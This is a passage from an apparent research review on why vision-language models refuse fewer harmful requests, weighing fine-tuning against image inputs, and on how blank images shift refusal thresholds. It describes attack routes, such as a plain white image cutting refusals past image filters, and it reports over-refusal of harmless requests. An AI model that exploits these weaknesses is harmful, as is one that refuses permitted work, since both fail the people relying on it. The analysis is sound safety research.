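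None of the scores on tests of trivia, reasoning, arithmetic and several languages moved by more than 3 points, so general damage to the network is an unlikely cause of the lost refusals. This doesn't hold for every VLM, since LLaVA-1.5-7B lost knowledge as well as refusals.

The model also refused far fewer safe questions, so it had become more likely to answer in general. The size of that drop is uncertain, because Lee and colleagues report that Llama-2-7B-Chat refused 68 per cent of XSTest's safe questions, whereas it refused about 32 per cent in Zong and colleagues' test. The system prompt or the scoring could account for the difference. The paper describes the scoring in two ways, as done by keywords in the main text and by GPT-4 in an appendix.

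Lee and colleagues also report repeating the experiment with Vicuna-1.5-7B, whose text ASR rose from 11.6 to 58.7 per cent. But all four scores for the resulting VLM are identical to those they list for the public LLaVA-1.5-7B. If both sets of scores come from the public model, the Vicuna result is based on unfiltered data and can't show whether filtering helps. Only the Llama-2 experiment would then support the clean-data result.

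### What the layer comparison shows

Lee and colleagues next examined where in the network the change occurs. Llama-2-7B has 32 layers, numbered 0 to 31. Li, Yao and colleagues (2024) had already identified layers 6 to 14 as "safety layers", which matter for recognising and refusing harmful requests.

Lee and colleagues describe their comparison as an analysis of the model's weights, but what they compared was hidden states. They gave the same harmful questions to Llama-2-7B-Chat and to the VLM made from it. At each layer, they took the hidden state at the last position, h from the original model and h′ from the VLM, and computed the cosine similarity:

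cos(h, h′) = (h · h′) / (|h| |h′|)

A value of 1 means the two vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles. The similarity was close to 1 in the earliest layers, about 0.5 in the safety layers and about 0.2 in the deepest ones. The similarity fell gradually during training, but in the safety layers it was already fairly low early on.

This fits the idea that fine-tuning disrupts the safety layers, but it doesn't establish that this disruption causes the lost refusals:

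- Each layer receives the output of the one before it, so a low similarity in layer 10 may come from changed weights in layer 3.
- The similarity was even lower in the deepest layers, so the safety layers do not stand out.
- A model that is about to answer has different hidden states from one that is about to refuse. The low similarity could therefore be a result of the lost refusals.
- Cosine similarity measures the total change in direction. It doesn't show whether the part of the hidden state that matters for refusing has changed.

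Lee and colleagues repeated the training with different groups of layers frozen. This is a better test because it changes the possible cause and measures the effect.

| Frozen layers | Text ASR | ASR with images | Accuracy on image tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6 | 97.3 | 64.3 |
| 0–5 | 65.3 | 98.4 | 65.1 |
| 6–14 | 41.3 | 91.5 | 65.2 |
| 15–31 | 61.6 | 97.9 | 48.3 |

Only freezing layers 6 to 14 lowered the attack success rate (ASR). The VLM kept its accuracy on image tasks, so the improvement was not a side effect of learning less about images. Changes to these layers therefore seem to contribute to the loss of refusals. But freezing them prevented only about a third of the rise in ASR from the backbone's 10.4 per cent, and it made little difference when requests included images.

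The table gives a text ASR of 58.6 per cent for a model trained without frozen layers, but the main result for what should be the same model is 54.4 per cent. Fraser and colleagues' work suggests that such differences arise easily. They produced 150 fine-tuned checkpoints from two language models, repeating each training run with five random seeds, which change only chance elements such as the order of the examples. In the most extreme case, a Llama model trained for four passes through Dolly fulfilled 73 per cent of SORRY-Bench requests with one seed and 82 per cent with another. Sampling the answers at random, as chatbots usually do, added to the variation.

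Their models and training method differ from Lee and colleagues', so the 9-point range is only a rough guide. By that standard, the 44-point rise is much too large to be due to chance, and the 17-point benefit of freezing layers 6 to 14 is probably real. The increases of 3 and 7 points from freezing other layers could be due to chance.

### Erased, or no longer triggered?

A higher attack success rate after training on clean data doesn't show what changed inside the model to weaken its refusals. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* that much apparent forgetting is reversible. They distinguish a model's knowledge from its ability to apply that knowledge to a task, and suggest that fine-tuning often disrupts only the ability to apply it.

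Zheng and colleagues use Qi and colleagues' obedience attack as their example. The attack cut Llama-2-7B-Chat's refusal rate on AdvBench requests from 100 per cent to zero. They then fine-tuned the attacked model on ten harmful requests paired with refusals that the original model had written, and the rate returned to about 99 per cent. It seems unlikely that ten examples could replace safety training that had used many thousands, so the model's original ability to refuse had probably survived the attack.

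Another possible explanation is that the ten refusals taught the model to refuse everything. AdvBench contains only harmful requests, so such a model would score 100 per cent. Ruling this out would require checking that the repaired model still answers harmless requests that sound dangerous, or giving the same ten examples to a model that never had safety training.

Zheng and colleagues ran a better-controlled experiment with invented biographies. After 150 training steps on biographies of new people, a model's accuracy on questions about the earlier people fell from nearly 100 to about 10 per cent. Brief retraining on half of the old questions brought accuracy on the other half back to nearly 100 per cent. The retraining data didn't contain the answers to that other half, so the model must have kept them.

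Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) explain how this can happen in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*. In their simplified model, each fact i has an input vector made of a part μ common to all facts and a part e specific to that fact:

k(i) = √α · μ + √(1 − α) · e(i)

α is larger when the facts have more in common. When the model learns new facts, the hidden states of all the old ones move at a rate of approximately −α · δ, where δ is the average error signal from the new facts. If the new answers all lie in one part of the vocabulary, their error signals are similar, so δ is large and the old hidden states shift together towards the new answers. The model stops giving the old answers, but the differences between the old facts remain. If the new answers are spread across the whole vocabulary, the error signals largely cancel out and the model doesn't suddenly lose the old answers.

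When Palit and colleagues subtracted the common shift from a small language model, the collapse disappeared. They also found a slower process that changes each fact separately and does lasting damage. Researchers can't tell the two apart from a single accuracy score.

The same may apply to refusals. LLaVA's training examples are overwhelmingly helpful answers, so they could shift the hidden states of all requests towards answering. That would fit Zong and colleagues' XSTest results, in which the VLMs answered more safe and unsafe questions than their backbones did but distinguished between the two about as well. But Palit and colleagues studied facts, not refusals. In their experiments, the hidden facts partly returned as training continued on the new data alone, whereas Lee and colleagues report that text ASR kept rising. Researchers could test the idea directly by subtracting the average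 shift from a fine-tuned VLM's hidden states and checking whether it starts refusing harmful text again.

It is also unclear which layers are damaged. Zheng and colleagues reduced forgetting by freezing a model's lowest layers, which raised accuracy on old tasks from 11 to 44 per cent, but doing the same in Lee and colleagues' VLM didn't help.

### Damage that shows mainly with an image

The tests of fine-tuning so far have used text-only requests. Gulati and Raval (2026) show in *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* that such tests can miss much of the damage. They fine-tuned Gemma3-4B, a finished, safety-trained VLM, on 1,500 photographs of faces paired with racist questions and answers. They then asked it ordinary questions on unrelated subjects, 150 in text alone and 250 about everyday photographs.

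Gulati and Raval sampled three answers to each question, had a judge model score each answer from 0 (no misalignment) to 100 (the most severe), and kept the worst. This score is not an ASR, because the questions were not harmful requests.

| Model | Text questions | Questions with images |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 8 | 1.19 | 39.12 |
| LoRA, rank 128 | 41.19 | 70.71 |

Before fine-tuning, the model scored 1.37 with images, meaning that it gave almost no misaligned answers. After fine-tuning at rank 8, where LoRA trains the fewest parameters, its score on the same questions and images was 38 points higher, so fine-tuning must have caused the rise. The model would still have looked undamaged in a text-only test. In the four-cell comparison, nearly the whole effect is therefore an interaction between changed weights and an image.

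A small rise in a VLM's ASR on text requests doesn't prove that fine-tuning did little harm, and a large difference in ASR between text and image requests may itself come from training.

Every example in Gulati and Raval's training data included an image, so the model may have learned to link the new behaviour to images. The same could happen with LLaVA's data. One could test this by training the same model on the same kind of racist answers without photographs and seeing whether the gap shrinks or reverses.

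The size of the gap is less certain than its direction. The text and image tests used different questions, and photographs of people may have given the model more chances to repeat the stereotypes it had learned. Keeping only the worst of three answers also raised the scores. Averaging the three instead lowered the rank-128 image score from 70.71 to 55.23, though images still gave higher scores than text at every rank.

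Gulati and Raval also mixed harmful and harmless examples and report a score of 39.12 when only a tenth of the data was harmful. They report the same score and margin of error for the rank-8 model trained on harmful data alone, so one of the two results may be a mistake. More importantly, their training data was deliberately harmful, and they started from a model that could already process images. Their results show that damage from fine-tuning can depend on an image, but not that ordinary vision-language fine-tuning damages a backbone in this way.

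### Newer model families

There is little evidence on whether newer VLMs lose refusals in the same way, because studies from 2025 and 2026 mostly test only the finished VLM. *MMAligner* (2026), for example, compares four VLMs' refusals with and without images but doesn't compare them to their backbones' refusals. *Think in Safety* (2025) reports weaker safety in most of 11 multimodal models trained to reason at length. That reasoning training is additional fine-tuning, so the results don't isolate the effect of adding vision.

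Lee and colleagues' tests of other public VLMs have the same limitation. On their text requests, the attack success rate was 55.8 per cent for LLaVA-NeXT-8B, 56.1 per cent for MiniCPM-V-2.6 and 85.5 per cent for Phi-3-Vision.

Microsoft's comparison of Phi-4-Multimodal with Phi-4-Mini is the closest to a before-and-after test, and it showed almost no difference on plain text requests. *Security Tensors as a Cross-Modal Bridge* (2025) reports that Llama-3.2-11B-Vision also remains well aligned on text, and that its layers 9 to 20 still respond differently to harmful and harmless text. But both designs leave the language model's original weights unchanged, so fine-tuning should do the least damage in these cases. There are no comparable figures for newer VLMs such as Qwen3-VL, whose developers retrain the whole language model.

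## What is the evidence that image inputs, not fine-tuning, are the cause?

The best evidence is that some VLMs answer more harmful requests with an image than without one, although their weights are the same in both cases. MiniGPT-4 does this too, and its developers never changed the language model's weights, so forgetting can't be the whole explanation. Guo and colleagues make the stronger claim that fine-tuning plays no part, but the evidence doesn't support it. They based the claim on plots of models' internal features, which could look much the same even if images did not affect how a model processes the request.

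### Guo and colleagues' argument

Guo and colleagues used VLGuard because it pairs each safe image with one harmless and one harmful instruction. Both instructions use the same image, so differences between images can't explain a difference between safe and unsafe inputs. They studied LLaVA-1.5-7B and two versions of its successor, LLaVA-NeXT, which are built on the language models Vicuna, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B.

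For each model they collected features from the last layer under three conditions:

- the original backbone with text only
- the fine-tuned VLM with text only
- the fine-tuned VLM with text and an image

Safe and unsafe instructions formed clearly separate groups in the backbone. After fine-tuning, the VLM kept most of that separation on text-only inputs, but the groups largely overlapped when an image was added. From this, Guo and colleagues infer that the image damaged safety alignment and that fine-tuning did little harm.

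The comparison between the VLM with and without an image uses the same weights in both conditions, so forgetting can't explain a difference between them.

Guo and colleagues also measured attention weights, which set how much one position in a network uses information from each of the others. With harmless instructions, LLaVA gave more weight to harmful images than to safe ones. When they kept the image and changed the instruction from safe to unsafe, the weights barely changed. They conclude that the image's harmful content attracts attention, and that this raises the risk of a harmful answer.

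This finding doesn't explain the plots, because the paired instructions come with safe images. It is also unclear where in the model the weights come from. The paper attributes them to a type of summary token found in LLaVA's image encoder but not in its language model. If Guo and colleagues measured the weights in the encoder, the instruction could not have affected them, since the encoder receives only the image.

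### Why the plots are weak evidence

Each feature vector contains 4,096 numbers. To draw them on a page, Guo and colleagues used t-SNE, a method that arranges points in two dimensions so that close neighbours stay close. For inputs i and j, it calculates one similarity, p, from the original vectors x and another, q, from the positions y in the plot:

p(i, j) ∝ exp(−|x(i) − x(j)|² / 2σ²)

q(i, j) ∝ 1 / (1 + |y(i) − y(j)|²)

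t-SNE then moves the points until q matches p as closely as possible. It sets σ, which controls how far a neighbourhood extends, separately for each point. The resulting plot shows which inputs are near each other, but the distances between groups mean little. t-SNE also doesn't use any information about which inputs are harmful. If harmful and harmless requests differ in only a few directions, and other differences are larger, the plot can mix them even though a later part of the model could still separate them.

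The way Guo and colleagues averaged the features makes such mixing likely. For text-only input they averaged over the text positions, but for input with an image they averaged over the text and image positions together. LLaVA-1.5 turns an image into 576 vectors. If the instruction has 24 tokens, the average is:

f = (576 · v + 24 · t) / 600 = 0.96 · v + 0.04 · t

Here v is the average over the image positions and t the average over the text positions. LLaVA-1.5 places the image before the request, as Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, note. The language model processes its input from left to right, so the instruction can't affect the image positions, and v is the same for both instructions in a pair. The two averages therefore differ by only

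0.04 · (t_unsafe − t_safe)

The gap between the safe and the unsafe instruction shrinks to a twenty-fifth of its size in the average, even if the image has no effect on the text positions. Almost all the remaining variation in the average comes from differences between pictures, so t-SNE would place the two instructions for each picture nearly on top of each other. This matches the remark in the figure's caption that unsafe points cover the safe ones in some panels. The dilution is greater for LLaVA-NeXT, which uses more vectors per image. Averaging over only the text positions in all three conditions would have avoided the problem.

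Clear separation between safe and unsafe instructions in a model's features also doesn't show that the model refuses the unsafe ones. The two kinds of instruction differ in subject and wording, so a language model could represent them differently without any safety training. When Guo and colleagues gave VLGuard's harmful instructions to several language models as text alone, Llama-3.1-8B answered 79.6 per cent of them by keyword scoring. Its predecessor, Llama-3-8B, is one of the backbones whose features clearly separate the two kinds of instruction. The VLM built from Llama-3-8B answered 86 per cent of the same instructions with the images, only about 6 points more than Llama-3.1-8B answered without them.

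Guo and colleagues explain that many of these instructions make sense only with the picture, and they give two examples that pose little real risk. This reasonably explains the high rate, but it also makes VLGuard a poor test of whether models still refuse harmful text-only requests.

The choice of test changes the result for Mistral-7B too. Mistral-7B answered 20.4 per cent of VLGuard's harmful instructions when given them as text, and the VLM built from it answered 78.1 per cent when given them with images. On VLSafe, whose questions don't depend on the picture, the figures were 13.2 and 15.4 per cent. The Mistral versions may not be identical, but the combined effect of fine-tuning and images was about 58 points on VLGuard and 2 on VLSafe.

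The plots also don't refute Zong and colleagues' finding that VLMs answer more harmful text requests than their backbones. One of the pairs that Guo and colleagues plotted, Vicuna-7B and LLaVA-1.5-7B, showed that increase. Both results can be true if fine-tuning mainly raised the threshold for refusing.

### Harmful answers with and without an image

In *Images are Achilles' Heel of Alignment*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2024) give the rates that are missing from the plots. They used GPT-4 to write 750 harmful instructions, 150 each on violence, financial crime, privacy violations, self-harm and animal abuse. Each instruction states its harmful aim in words. They chose a matching picture for each one from a Google image search.

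They gave the instructions to each backbone, and then to its VLM without an image, with a blank image, and with the matching harmful picture. Beaver-dam-7B, a judge model trained on human ratings of harm, scored the answers. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) in per cent.

| VLM and training of its backbone | Backbone, text | VLM, text | VLM, blank image | VLM, harmful image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
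| LLaVA-1.5-7B, full fine-tuning | 28.9 | 26.1 | 54.1 | 68.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, LoRA | 28.9 | 26.7 | 51.7 | 62.8 |
| MiniGPT-v2, LoRA | 0.1 | 8.7 | 34.0 | 43.9 |
| MiniGPT-4, frozen | 0.1 | 2.8 | 8.8 | 23.5 |

The LLaVA-1.5 results fit Guo and colleagues' account well. On text, the fully fine-tuned VLM was slightly safer than Vicuna. A blank image added 28 points and a harmful one added 42. A blank image contains no information about the request, so details supplied by the picture can't explain why LLaVA answered more often with one.

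MiniGPT-v2 fits this explanation less well, because its attack success rate rose by 8.5 points on text, in the same direction as the 19-point rise that Zong and colleagues measured on AdvBench. The images still had a larger effect, with blank ones adding 25 points and harmful ones adding 35.

Zong's and Li's results for LLaVA probably differ because Li and colleagues used a different sample of requests and a judge that counts harmful content rather than missing refusal phrases. The fine-tuning effect for LLaVA is therefore near zero on some harmful text requests and clearly positive on others.

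Li and colleagues also conclude that safety alignment suffers more when training changes more parameters. The LLaVA results give this little support. Compared with LoRA, full fine-tuning led to an ASR 5 points higher with harmful images and 2 points higher with blank ones, but half a point lower on text. Zong and colleagues had found LoRA less safe than full fine-tuning on every text test when they used the original training data.

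Images don't have this effect on every VLM. In Li and colleagues' tests, adding a blank image raised Gemini Pro Vision's ASR from 0 to 23.3 per cent but barely changed GPT-4V's, which went from 4.8 to 3.9 per cent. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* reports that five of ten newer models refused more than 90 per cent of harmful text requests whether the image was harmful, blank or absent. Guo and colleagues' explanation therefore can't generally hold for such models, at least when the harm is stated in the text.

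### VLMs with a frozen backbone

The cleanest test is a VLM whose language model was frozen while vision was added, because a model can't forget anything if its weights never change. According to their developers, MiniGPT-4, InstructBLIP and Llama 3.2 Vision were all built this way, though they differ in which other parts were trained.

In *MiniGPT-4*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2023) trained only one linear projection. They froze the language model (Vicuna), the image encoder and the Q-Former, a small network that condenses the encoder's output into a fixed number of vectors. Li and colleagues tested a version of MiniGPT-4 that used Llama-2-7B-Chat as its language model, which they also list as frozen.

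MiniGPT-4's ASR rose from 2.8 per cent on text alone (21 of the 750 requests) to 8.8 per cent with a blank image (66) and 23.5 per cent with a harmful one (176). These differences are too large to attribute to chance in the choice of requests, and they show that an image can raise the number of harmful answers without any change to the language model. But the effect varied by subject. A blank image raised ASR on animal abuse from 5.3 to 15.3 per cent but lowered it on self-harm from 1.3 per cent to 0.

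In *InstructBLIP*, Dai, Li and colleagues (2023) froze the image encoder and the language model and trained the Q-Former. The Q-Former receives the user's instruction as well as the image, so it can produce different image vectors for different requests. Zong and colleagues tested ten VLMs on VLGuard, including two sizes of InstructBLIP, and all ten often answered harmful requests. But every request came with an image, and no study seems to have published InstructBLIP's refusal rates with and without an image.

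Llama 3.2 Vision also keeps its original language model unchanged. Meta says it trained the image encoder and the added cross-attention layers but left the language model's parameters alone so that developers could use the model in place of Llama 3.1. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, Meta first trained the added layers with the pretrained language model frozen, then swapped in the instruction-tuned weights and kept those frozen too. It later trained the vision parts further on human preferences between answers.

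The trained part is far larger here than in MiniGPT-4. In the largest model Meta describes, the cross-attention layers have about 100 billion parameters, so training them could change the model's behaviour a great deal without changing the original weights.

Llama 3.2 Vision is also a poor test because Meta trained it to resist harmful image inputs. *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* cites the model card for the 90-billion-parameter version, which lists many synthetic training examples meant to protect against adversarial images and jailbreak attempts.

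According to *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026), the extra training was meant to make the model refuse harmful instructions without external filters. A low attack success rate (ASR) with images could therefore reflect that training rather than the refusals the language model already had.

There seems to be no published comparison of how often Llama 3.2 Vision refuses the same requests with and without an image. *Layer-wise Alignment* (2024) shows that the model's answers depend on how it processes the image. The study paired harmful text with safe images and gave the language model the output of different layers of the image encoder. The attack success rate changed irregularly from layer to layer, although the language model and the requests stayed the same. But Meta had not trained the model to work with the encoder cut short in this way, so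 the result may be weak evidence about ordinary use.

Images optimised to jailbreak VLMs can also work on those with frozen backbones. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024), Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues used such images to jailbreak every VLM they attacked directly, though most of those VLMs had fine-tuned backbones.

### Filling the four cells

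In Li and colleagues' tests, MiniGPT-4 and MiniGPT-v2 both use Llama-2-7B-Chat, but MiniGPT-4 keeps its weights frozen while MiniGPT-v2 fine-tunes it with LoRA. Together they allow a rough version of the four-cell comparison. The backbone on text provides the starting rate, MiniGPT-4 provides the rate for the original weights with an image, and MiniGPT-v2 provides the rates for the fine-tuned weights with and without an image. We can then estimate how much of the rise from the backbone on text to MiniGPT-v2 with an image comes from fine-tuning and how much comes from the image.

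| Part of the rise in ASR, in percentage points | Blank image | Harmful image |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning alone | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| Image alone | 8.7 | 23.3 |
| Fine-tuning and image combined | 16.7 | 11.9 |
| Total | 33.9 | 43.7 |

With harmful images, slightly more than half of the rise appears without any fine-tuning of the language model. With blank images, only a quarter does, and about half requires both fine-tuning and an image. Neither explanation alone accounts for these figures. Fine-tuning seems to make the model more sensitive to images as well as less safe on text.

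However, the size of the combined part depends on the unit. A blank image multiplied MiniGPT-4's text-only attack success rate by about three and MiniGPT-v2's by about four, while a harmful image multiplied them by eight and five, respectively. These ratios show no consistent sign that fine-tuning strengthens the effect of images.

MiniGPT-4's text-only result also shows a source of error. Its language model has the same weights as the backbone, so forgetting can't explain why it answered 21 harmful text requests when the backbone answered one. A likely reason is the prompt format, meaning the standing instructions and the markers around the user's turn. Zhu and colleagues designed MiniGPT-4's format for Vicuna, and a format other than Llama-2's own could weaken its refusals. If formatting alone can add 2.7 points, it may also explain some of MiniGPT-v2's 8.5-point rise on text.

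The larger problem is that the two VLMs differ in their training data and in how they connect the encoder to the language model, as well as in whether the language model's weights changed. MiniGPT-4 may also be worse at producing any useful answer. Zhu and colleagues report that it repeated itself and wrote fragments after the first stage of training, and that a second stage made these problems less common. A judge that looks for harmful content would count a garbled reply as safe, even if the model had not refused.

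Frozen models from 2026 can have similar trouble with unfamiliar input. Lee and colleagues trained GLM-5.2's projector only on single images. When they tested the model on questions with several images, 44.5 per cent of its responses contained no usable answer, compared with 1.7 per cent when the same questions had no images. Keyword scoring could count such responses as successful attacks, so tests of frozen VLMs need to count them separately.

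### The missing matched comparison

A better experiment would build two VLMs from the same safety-trained language model, using the same encoder, projector, data and prompt format, but update the language model during training in only one of them. Each VLM would receive the same harmful requests as text alone, with a blank image, and with a photograph. No published study appears to have done this.

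It would not be hard to compare refusals between a model trained with its language model frozen and one trained with it unfrozen. *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs* already trained an adapter on LLaVA-1.5's data with the language model frozen in both stages. The remaining steps are to repeat the second stage with the language model unfrozen and test refusals in both versions.

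The closest existing result comes from Lee, Kim and colleagues, who froze layers 6 to 14 of Llama-2 during fine-tuning. This helped with text requests but made little difference with images. However, the other 23 layers still changed, and the attack success rate with images was so close to 100 per cent that any further increase from fine-tuning would be hard to measure.

### Training can act through the projector

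Even a matched comparison would not completely separate the effects of training from those of image inputs, because the projector or adapter could learn during training to produce image vectors that discourage refusals. Zhu and colleagues describe the projector's output as a soft prompt, a series of vectors that steers a language model as written instructions would.

MiniGPT-4's projector was not trained to preserve refusals. The first stage of training used about 5 million image-caption pairs, and the second used about 3,500 detailed image descriptions. Zhu and colleagues used ChatGPT to correct errors in those descriptions and filtered out the apologies it sometimes added, such as "I'm sorry I made a mistake". In every example the projector learned from, the right response to an image was to describe it. This training could explain some of the rise in harmful answers with a blank image,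 even though the language model's weights never changed.

Lee and colleagues show that more training can also undo this kind of influence. After the projectors had suppressed the language models' reasoning, the researchers trained the projectors with reinforcement learning on maths problems shown as images. A quarter of the available reward was for writing some reasoning and half was for a correct answer. The language models stayed frozen throughout, yet the reasoning returned at every model size tested.

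Researchers could test refusals with the same method by training two projectors for one frozen language model, one on ordinary image descriptions and the other on the same descriptions plus refusals of harmful requests. If the VLM with the second projector refused harmful requests as reliably with an image as without one, and still answered harmless requests, the projector's training would explain the weakness better than the mere presence of an image. If both VLMs still answered more harmful requests with an image than without one, the cause would more likely be how the language model handles image vectors of any kind.

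## Does a blank image change how often a model refuses?

Adding a blank image changes how often most open VLMs refuse, but some refuse more and others less. Zhang and colleagues attached a plain white image to harmless and harmful requests and measured refusals in 22 settings of 17 models, where a setting is one model with its reasoning mode on or off. The image clearly moved the threshold for refusing in 17 of the 22 settings, leading to more refusals in ten and fewer in seven. It had opposite effects on two versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B that were fine-tuned on different data.

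A white image contains nothing harmful and no information about the request, so it tests whether merely adding an image matters. Earlier tests mostly found that models refused less often with a blank image. In *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models*, LLaVA-1.5-7B gave unsafe answers to 1.9 per cent of VLSafe's malicious questions as text alone, 56.9 per cent with a blank image and 61.5 per cent with the original photographs. In *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) treat the rise that Li and colleagues found with a blank image as a sign that image input introduces a systemic weakness.

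These figures all come from harmful requests. Only a test that also includes harmless requests can show whether the image makes a model worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones or just more likely to answer both.

### Measuring the refusal threshold

Zhang and colleagues use signal detection theory, which also helped to interpret Zong and colleagues' XSTest results, but they calculate the position of the threshold as well as d′. They assume that the harm scores of harmless and harmful requests form two bell curves of equal width. If H is the share of harmful requests that the model refuses and F the share of harmless ones, then:

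d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

As before, z is a position on the normal curve and d′ measures how well the model separates the two kinds of request. The threshold's position relative to the midpoint between the curves is c, and a lower c means more refusals. Because z is infinite at refusal rates of 0 and 100 per cent, Zhang and colleagues add half a refusal to each count and one request to each total before calculating the rates.

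They report the threshold shift as c for text alone minus c with the image, so a positive shift means that the model refuses more. The LLaVA-1.5-7B version that Zong and colleagues trained on cleaned data shows how this works:

- **Text only:** the model refused 61.8 per cent of harmful requests and 20.9 per cent of harmless ones. The z values are 0.30 and −0.81, so d′ = 1.11 and c ≈ 0.25.
- **Blank image:** it refused 29.3 and 4.8 per cent. The z values are −0.54 and −1.66, so d′ = 1.12 and c = 1.10.

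The threshold shift is 0.25 − 1.10 = −0.85, while d′ hardly changed. The model separated harmful from harmless requests about as well as before, but it became much more likely to answer both. It dropped more than three quarters of its refusals of harmless requests. The results for harmful requests alone would wrongly suggest that it had stopped detecting harm in about a third of cases.

System prompts can have a similar effect on language models. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) tested 13 models on the same requests under different system prompts. Every model refused more readily when the prompt put refusing unsafe requests first than when it put answering first. The average threshold, c, was 0.30 under the first kind of prompt and 0.55 under the second. The effects on d′ were smaller and less consistent. In Zhang and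 colleagues' tests, a blank image moved the threshold by an average of 0.42, ignoring direction. That is more than the 0.25 difference between the two kinds of system prompt, although the two studies used different models and requests.

### More refusals in some models, fewer in others

The requests came from OR-Bench, a test of over-refusal. There were 1,319 harmless requests that sounded risky, such as a question about inventing an online persona for a prank, and 655 harmful ones. None mentioned an image. Zhang and colleagues sent each request as text alone, with the white image, with one fixed photograph, with one of twenty photographs in rotation, and with neutral filler text. Gemma-4-31B, which was not one of the models tested, judged whether each response was a refusal.

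The table shows some of the settings, with refusals in per cent. Models without a note on reasoning have no switchable mode.

| Setting | Threshold shift | Change in d′ | Harmful: text → blank | Harmless: text → blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking | +0.76 | −0.14 | 71.0 → 89.2 | 5.8 → 23.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct | +0.73 | −0.34 | 90.1 → 96.8 | 40.0 → 74.1 |
| Gemma-3-12B | +0.69 | +0.02 | 76.9 → 92.5 | 4.5 → 15.6 |
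| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | +0.52 | −0.47 | 96.9 → 98.5 | 50.3 → 77.6 |
| InternVL3.5-8B, reasoning on | +0.15 | −0.25 | 76.8 → 77.4 | 3.5 → 6.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, reasoning off | −0.12 (unclear) | +0.43 | 98.6 → 98.9 | 81.4 → 71.1 |
| InternVL3.5-8B, reasoning off | −0.26 | −0.32 | 95.4 → 89.6 | 31.5 → 27.8 |
| Pixtral-12B | −0.29 | −0.75 | 48.2 → 23.8 | 3.6 → 4.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | −0.54 | +0.11 | 97.5 → 93.4 | 50.8 → 27.8 |
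| MiMo-VL-7B-RL, reasoning on | −0.95 | +0.36 | 90.7 → 71.0 | 22.9 → 3.0 |

In the stricter settings, the main problem is over-refusal. Qwen3-VL-2B refused three quarters of the harmless requests when they came with a white image. In the looser settings, refusals of harmful requests fell by 4 to 32.5 points. An attacker could easily exploit this, and a filter that looks for harmful pictures would not block the image. The fall in refusals is an upper limit on the attacker's gain, because Zhang and colleagues did not check whether the answers contained anything harmful.

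In 14 settings, refusal rates changed clearly for both harmless and harmful requests, and each time the two rates moved in the same direction, as they would if the threshold had moved. But the threshold shift averages the changes in z(H) and z(F), so it can also differ from zero when only one of them changes. In Pixtral-12B, refusals of harmful requests halved while refusals of harmless ones stayed about the same. If only the threshold had moved, refusals of harmless requests would have fallen from 3.6 per cent to less than 1. Pixtral therefore became worse at separating the two kinds of request, at least with a blank image. With the single photograph, its d′ fell by only 0.18. Across all 22 settings, the blank image clearly lowered d′ in eight and clearly raised it in three, with no clear change in the other eleven.

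Refusals can change even when the threshold shift is unclear. With the image, Qwen3.8-27B refused harmless requests ten percentage points less often and harmful ones about as often. The two changes in z partly cancel in c, and d′ rises.

The results do not depend much on the judge. A second judge, Llama-3-70B, agreed with the first on 95.3 per cent of about 86,000 responses. In each of the 16 settings with a clear shift under both judges, the two shifts went in the same direction. When Zhang and colleagues widened the intervals to account for 22 comparisons, only the smallest of the 17 shifts became unclear.

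It is less clear why a given model becomes stricter or looser, and Zhang and colleagues leave this open. Size does not explain it, because two editions of Qwen3-VL-8B moved in opposite directions, by +0.52 for Instruct and −0.54 for Thinking. InternVL3.5-8B also moved in opposite directions with its reasoning mode on and off, although its weights were the same. Reasoning before answering can therefore change the effect of an image, but not in a consistent direction. Kimi-VL became stricter in both its Instruct and Thinking editions, and MiMo-VL became looser in both modes.

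Xia, Chen and colleagues (2025) had already found in *Reimagining Safety Alignment with An Image* that the effect of a white image depends on the model. With a white image, InternVL2.5-4B refused less on every test they ran. Its refusals fell from 51.8 to 12.1 per cent on the harmless requests they took from OR-Bench, and from 89.6 to 74.5 per cent on one set of handwritten jailbreak prompts. Refusals of ordinary requests with nothing risky about them barely changed, going from 2 to 1.5 per cent. A shift in the model's refusal threshold would produce this pattern, since it most affects requests close to the threshold.

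In Xia and colleagues' results, LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral is an exception to the rule that refusal rates for risky-sounding harmless requests and jailbreak prompts rise or fall together. With a white image, it refused fewer of the harmless requests (10.5 per cent instead of 14.8) and more of the jailbreak prompts (45.3 per cent instead of 36.7). Black, grey, noisy and natural images had the same two effects. A shift in the model's refusal threshold can't produce this pattern.

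The way Xia and colleagues ran the test may partly explain the exception. They used keywords to identify refusals of harmless requests, but for jailbreak prompts they counted any response without harmful content as a refusal, which could include a description of the white picture. Their jailbreak prompts also included character strings optimised to break language models, and these strings may stop working when the input around them changes.

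*Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* concludes that refusal depends "primarily on the text query, not the image", but in its results, adding a blank image raised Qwen3-VL-2B's refusal rate from 85.6 to 95.6 per cent. Many of the other models it tested refused nearly all the openly harmful requests with or without an image, so a shift in their threshold for refusing would be hard to see.

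### Photographs and filler text

Photographs had much the same effect as the blank white image. Across the 22 settings, the shift from the blank image correlated at 0.97 with the shift from the single photograph and at 0.93 with the shift from the twenty photographs. The main exceptions were Kimi-VL-A3B-Instruct, which shifted by +0.64 with the blank image but only +0.12 with the twenty photographs, and GLM-4.6V-Flash without reasoning, which shifted clearly only with photographs.

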